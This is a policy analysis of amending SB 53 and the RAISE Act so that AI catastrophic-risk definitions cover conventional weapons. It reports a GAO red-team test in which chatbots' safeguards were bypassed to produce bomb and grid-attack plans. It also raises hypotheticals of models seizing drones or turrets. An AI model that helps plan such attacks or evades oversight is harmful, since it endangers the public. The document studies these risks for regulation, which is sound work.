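Three cases show how the proposals differ. In the first, a man builds a truck bomb with expert help from a frontier model and kills 80 people at a market. In the second, an attacker gets the model to write software that lets one person steer 60 drones, each carrying a small explosive charge, into a stadium. He chooses the targets and can recall the drones at any time. In the third, an American company uses the model to design a conventional missile under a lawful contract with the Air Force or an allied government. The current definition covers none of these cases, because the weapons are conventional and people stay in control throughout.

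#### Naming the weapons

The simplest amendment adds words to the list in the weapons-assistance clause. A broad version would insert "or conventional" before "weapon". The clause would then cover every weapon, making the list of types redundant.

This version would cover the truck bomb and the drones, but it would also cover the missile, because the weapons-assistance clause does not require a crime. If the missile worked as intended and killed 60 enemy soldiers, the model's developer would have to count those deaths as a catastrophic risk. The federal-activity exclusion would exempt the Air Force's lawful use of the missile but not an ally's.

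The present list hardly raises this problem. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and very few governments build nuclear ones, so almost all expert help with CBRN weapons outside the federal government is help with something illegal. Adding conventional weapons would raise the problem because armies routinely buy them.

A narrower version would add "or an explosive or incendiary device able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people". Congress used a similar test in its definition for foreign-intelligence surveillance, which asks whether a device can cause mass casualties. Drafters could also borrow the American military's term "CBRNE", whose "E" stands for high-yield explosives, but they would have to specify a minimum yield.

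The truck bomb easily meets the narrower test. The drones might not, because none of the 60 charges could kill 50 people by itself, so the drafters would need to add "or a set of devices designed for use together" to cover them. The test would not cover guns. The missile would still be covered if its warhead were large enough, unless the amendment exempted weapons that a licensed manufacturer makes for a government with federal approval. The drafters should also replace "creation or release" with "creation or use", since people don't usually describe setting off a bomb as releasing it.

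#### Adding a comparable-severity clause

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity to the ones it listed. That wording would not work well in the current definition, which is structured differently. SB 1047 listed harms, so a court could compare an unlisted harm with the listed ones. The current definition sets the severity of harm in its threshold and then lists things a model might do. A bare reference to comparable severity would either repeat the threshold, making the list pointless, or require a further level of severity that nobody has specified.

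A workable version would be a fourth clause about the model's conduct, such as "providing other expert-level assistance, or engaging in other conduct, that endangers public safety to a similar degree". This would probably cover the truck bomb and the drones. The developer could argue that "a similar degree" means similar to a pandemic or a nerve agent, which might kill thousands, but the threshold of 50 applies to those too.

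This wording works better for the missile than the others do. "Public safety" ordinarily means the safety of civilians, so the developer could argue that an ally's lawful strike on an enemy base does not endanger public safety.

#### Dropping the list

Legislators could instead delete all three clauses and end the definition at "a single incident involving a frontier model". The definition would then cover the truck bomb, the drones, and a power grid attack in which a hacker directs every step. It would also cover the allied missile.

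The amendment would also cover many dangers that have nothing to do with weapons or crime. If an airline's maintenance software ran on a frontier model and failed to detect a cracked part, the resulting crash could kill 150 people. Some people would want an AI safety law to cover that, but the amendment would turn SB 53 from a law about a few extreme dangers into something close to a general product-safety law for a handful of companies. Only the exclusions and the phrases "foreseeable and material" and "materially contribute" would limit its scope.

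#### Letting an agency add categories

The fourth approach keeps the current list but gives an agency the power to extend it, for example with the words "the office may by regulation add a type of weapon if it finds, on published evidence, that frontier models substantially help people to make or use it". The treatment of the bomb and the drones would not change until the agency acted. The agency could exempt licensed manufacturers in the same regulation and correct the wording later without a new bill.

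California legislators have twice considered a weaker power of this kind. One version of SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "large developer", according to a California State Assembly (2025) analysis. These powers could have changed which models or companies the law covered, but not which dangers, and the enacted SB 53 includes neither.

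A power to add weapons would go further but would probably be valid. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court accepted that legislators may leave details to others once they have settled the basic policy and provided safeguards against abuse. New York's highest court was stricter in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a state health council's smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. An express grant of power with a clear test would meet most of that objection.

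| Amendment | Truck bomb | Drones that a person directs | Missile for the Air Force | Missile for an ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | No |
| Add "or conventional" | Yes | Yes | Lawful federal use excluded | Yes |
| Add explosive or incendiary devices able to cause more than 50 casualties | Yes | Only if the drones count together | Lawful federal use excluded | Yes, if the warhead is large enough and there is no exemption |
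| Add a comparable-severity clause | Probably | Probably | Lawful federal use excluded | Arguably not |
| Drop the list | Yes | Yes | Lawful federal use excluded | Yes |
| Let an agency add categories | After a rule | After a rule | Lawful federal use excluded | Depends on the rule |

The narrow explosives entry gives the most sensible results in these cases, provided it counts the drones together and exempts licensed manufacturers. Developers would also know what to test for. The entry's main drawback is that it leaves out mass shootings, although expert help probably makes less difference to a gunman than to a bomber.

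### What studies have measured

The value of these amendments depends partly on how much uplift models give people who want to make or use conventional weapons. Very little research has measured this directly.

The most detailed public test is GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). In spring 2026, GAO staff tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, four of the most widely used chatbots, on one scenario each. Two produced plans for vehicle bombs meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours. Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged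 them viable.

The narrow explosives entry would cover the two vehicle bombs. The firearms attack on the grid would qualify only under one of the broader amendments, and only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 casualties.

GAO's results are strong evidence that determined users can defeat chatbots' safeguards, but weaker evidence of uplift. GAO set out to find what the platforms would produce, and its summary does not describe a comparison group that tried to write the same plans with only a search engine. A novice may also be unable to build the device, even with a plan that experts consider viable.

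The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which analysts tried one method of bypassing safeguards on three popular platforms. The subjects included explosives.

Measuring uplift requires a control group. In a 2024 RAND Corporation study of biological attacks, some teams planned an attack with the internet alone and others also had a chatbot. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability. The study used 2023 models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the design would work for other weapons.

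No known published study with a control group covers explosives, armed drones or firearms. Records of real plots, such as those the research center ICCT and Tech Against Terrorism have collected, show that attackers used chatbots but not what they would have managed without them.

Drones would be easier to study safely than explosives. Researchers could ask novices to direct several small, unarmed drones to a set of markers, give half of the novices a frontier model, and compare how many in each group succeed. A large difference would be relevant to both halves of the definition, because software that helps a person fly a swarm may also let a model fly one.

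### Arguments for widening the definition

Attackers who kill dozens of people nearly always use guns, explosives or vehicles. The best-known exception, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, injured thousands of people but killed far fewer than the Oklahoma City truck bomb did a month later. A law about mass-casualty dangers from AI that doesn't cover help with conventional weapons therefore leaves out the weapons used in most mass-casualty attacks.

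Supporters of the current list can answer that the past is a poor guide here, since a new pathogen could kill more people than every terrorist bombing in history, and that it makes sense to start with the worst case. But the laws also cover smaller events. Their threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, and at that level a truck bomb is as serious as a small release of nerve gas.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, has criticized the focus on CBRN weapons for a different reason. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that it has crowded out discussion of how armies already use AI, especially for intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets. In their view, these uses are a matter of life and death for civilians now, whereas the CBRN scenarios are hypothetical. They also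 warned that adversaries could exploit the personal data in commercial models to find targets, and that an army relying on such models gives attackers new ways into its systems. They suggested that military AI may need to be kept separate from commercial models and personal data.

None of the four amendments would do much about these concerns. Naming explosives would make no difference, because choosing a target is not creating a weapon. Dropping the list would cover targeting by foreign armies, but the federal-activity exclusion would still leave out lawful American operations. Legislators who wanted to address the concerns of Khlaaf and colleagues would have to narrow that exclusion first. Even then, SB 53 would produce risk assessments but would not separate military AI from commercial AI.

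Khlaaf and colleagues also objected to the policy debate's reliance on computing thresholds. Both state laws use such a threshold, so they would not cover a smaller model that an army trained to pick targets, even if their definitions of catastrophic risk included conventional weapons.

A more modest argument for an amendment is that it would produce evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which legislators may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. Requiring developers to assess a risk is a fairly undemanding way to deal with that dilemma, and legislators could repeal the amendment if developers found little uplift.

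### Arguments against

#### Public information and scarce materials

The public-information exclusion would still apply after an amendment, so a developer whose model only repeated old manuals would have a short assessment to write. Critics of an amendment can argue that models add little because so much about bombs is already public, but this is a better reason to expect few covered cases than to leave explosives off the list. The argument is also weak for software that a model writes for one attacker's drones.

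Most would-be bombers may also lack materials rather than knowledge. Federal law generally requires a license or permit to buy commercial explosives, and sellers may notice a stranger who wants large amounts of certain chemicals. If materials are the main obstacle, better advice changes little. But materials are an even greater obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, and the legislatures still included nuclear weapons in their definitions. The argument mostly fails for drones, because anyone can legally buy the aircraft. Software and engineering are a larger part of the difficulty, and a frontier model can help with both.

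#### Ordinary engineering

Quarries, demolition firms and film crews use explosives, and companies that put on light shows fly hundreds of drones in formation. Their engineers ask many of the same questions an attacker would. A developer can filter out detailed questions about nerve agents with little effect on most of its customers, but filtering questions about drone software would hinder farmers, surveyors and students.

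Neither state law requires such a filter, since each company chooses its own safeguards. A developer could assess its model's help with armed drones and then rely on a less disruptive safeguard, such as investigating accounts that also ask about crowds or explosives. The overlap with ordinary engineering is still a good reason to prefer the narrow amendment. Under the broad one, a developer would have to consider everything from rifle parts to jet engines to decide which posed a material risk.

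#### Vague duties and their cost

A comparable-severity clause is hard to comply with because a developer cannot test for a danger nobody has named. After an attack, an attorney general could argue that the company's framework should have covered it. The exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements would protect the company from a claim that it had misled the public, but it does not expressly cover a claim that its framework was incomplete. A court might also hesitate to impose a penalty under such general wording. Dropping the list would create even more of this uncertainty.

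New duties also cost money. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, objected that OpenAI's proposals for SB 53 could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies by raising costs for newer ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This objection has less force for weapons testing, because the duty to assess would fall on large frontier developers, which can afford to hire explosives experts.

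#### Federal control of arms

A state that added conventional weapons to an AI law would be legislating in an area where Congress already regulates firearms, explosives and arms exports in detail, but Congress has expressly left the states room to do so. The firearms and explosives chapters of the federal criminal code override state law only where the two directly conflict. Those chapters also regulate the people who make, sell and possess weapons, and do not require an AI company to find out whether its model can teach someone to build a bomb.

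Arms exports are more sensitive, because the federal government decides which weapons American companies may sell abroad. If a state required a developer to treat an approved missile sale as a catastrophic risk, opponents could argue that the state was interfering in foreign policy. An exemption for licensed manufacturers would remove most of that conflict.

### Who can change the text

#### California

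California's Legislature can amend SB 53 with a majority vote in each house and the governor's signature. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. To act sooner, legislators would usually need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house, or another route such as a budget bill (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

The Department of Technology may not raise the subject in its yearly review, because the review does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the review as guidance on the "scope of entities" the law covers. The department could still mention explosives, but it has no duty to study them, and legislators have no duty to respond.

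Californians can also pass laws by ballot initiative. One proposed measure would create a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members, to which large AI companies would submit safety plans. The Attorney General's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), lists workforce displacement, safety and loss of human control as examples of the harms those plans would address. "Safety" could include harm from almost any weapon, so the commission might cover conventional weapons without an amendment to SB 53.

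#### New York

New York's legislature can amend the RAISE Act in the same general way. The AI office in the Department of Financial Services can recommend an amendment in its yearly report to the governor, the leaders of both houses and the committees on technology.

Section 1429 of the act, in the New York State Senate's text, determines whether the office could add explosives itself. It gives the office two powers. The first is to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office could use this power to settle what the existing words mean, for example by declaring that a bomb with added chlorine is a chemical weapon. It could not declare that an ordinary fertilizer bomb is one, because that would change the definition, and under *Boreali* the courts would readily hold that only the legislature may do that.

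The second power is more promising. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It might require large developers to publish whether they test their models for help with explosives or armed drones, and what they found. Legislators would then learn whether omitting conventional weapons from the definition matters, without changing the definition or requiring any developer to set a threshold.

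Developers could reasonably object that permission to "consider" a requirement is not clearly permission to impose one, although the sentence would serve no purpose in a section on rulemaking if the office could only consider requirements. They could also object that the examples that follow concern incidents and frameworks, not new subjects for testing, but the list is expressly not exhaustive. Any requirement must also be consistent with the act's purpose, which developers would say is to manage catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The office could cite the legislative findings, which call for developers to take due care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks" and do not mention particular weapons in that passage. A modest request for information would probably survive a challenge, but a rule requiring a full assessment of every conventional weapon probably would not.

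### Changes under discussion in California

OpenAI published its request to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, 2026, in the last days of the legislative session. The company asked for monitoring for serious incidents and better cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's description of a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The request does not mention conventional weapons. If a model in training took over a test drone and flew it at engineers, this would fit OpenAI's description only if the model had also broken into a third party's systems and exposed their data.

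The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on September 18, directed the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. It listed four subjects: independent auditors stationed inside large developers' labs, independent verification of frameworks and risk reports, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include recent losses of control.

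The order's preamble refers to people who apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI products. It does not mention conventional weapons, and the four subjects do not include the definition of catastrophic risk. Two of them would still affect a model that operates a weapon. A wider definition of incidents could make a developer report a test in which a model seized control of a gun turret, even if nobody was hurt. A kill switch could stop a model that was flying armed drones if the model could not disable it, but it would not stop a bomber who had already copied down the model's advice.

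The agency's recommendations go further than the order required. According to the Governor of California's November 18 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of the proposals in the announcement concerns a particular type of weapon.

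The baseline standards could nevertheless matter more for conventional weapons than any change to the definition. Companies now decide what to test, within the limits of the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. If the state wrote the standards, it could require companies to test whether their models give expert help with explosives, unless the new law tied the standards to SB 53's definition.

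California legislators may soon have to decide whether to cover conventional weapons. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). His campaign platform promised "firm guardrails around real harms", including threats to critical infrastructure and AI that "accelerates dangerous capabilities". That wording could cover bombs and drones, though it does not name them. A bill on the November recommendations would be the most obvious place to add an amendment on explosives, since legislators would already be rewriting the same law.

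### Federal preemption

Congress could pass a law overriding all of these state choices, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in August 2026 The Next Web still described Congress as deadlocked.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Adding conventional weapons to SB 53 without exempting licensed manufacturers would make that easier, because the administration could argue that California was burdening the defense industry and foreign arms sales.

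The new Congress may be more willing to legislate. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that Chamber of Progress wants federal standards after Democrats take the majority in January. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects an opportunity to pass one in the first part of 2027. OpenAI's strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", is for states to pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard. If Congress adopted the states' definition, the federal law would have the same gap for conventional weapons.

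The gap would then be harder to close. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in its critique of SB 53 that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can update its law fairly easily, whereas Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, which incidents developers must report and what their frameworks must contain. The agency might be able to use the last of these powers to require a section on explosives, unless Congress limited frameworks to a fixed list of dangers.

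Newsom has asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". California or New York could still add explosives to its own definition under a federal floor, but only Congress could make that change under a federal ceiling.
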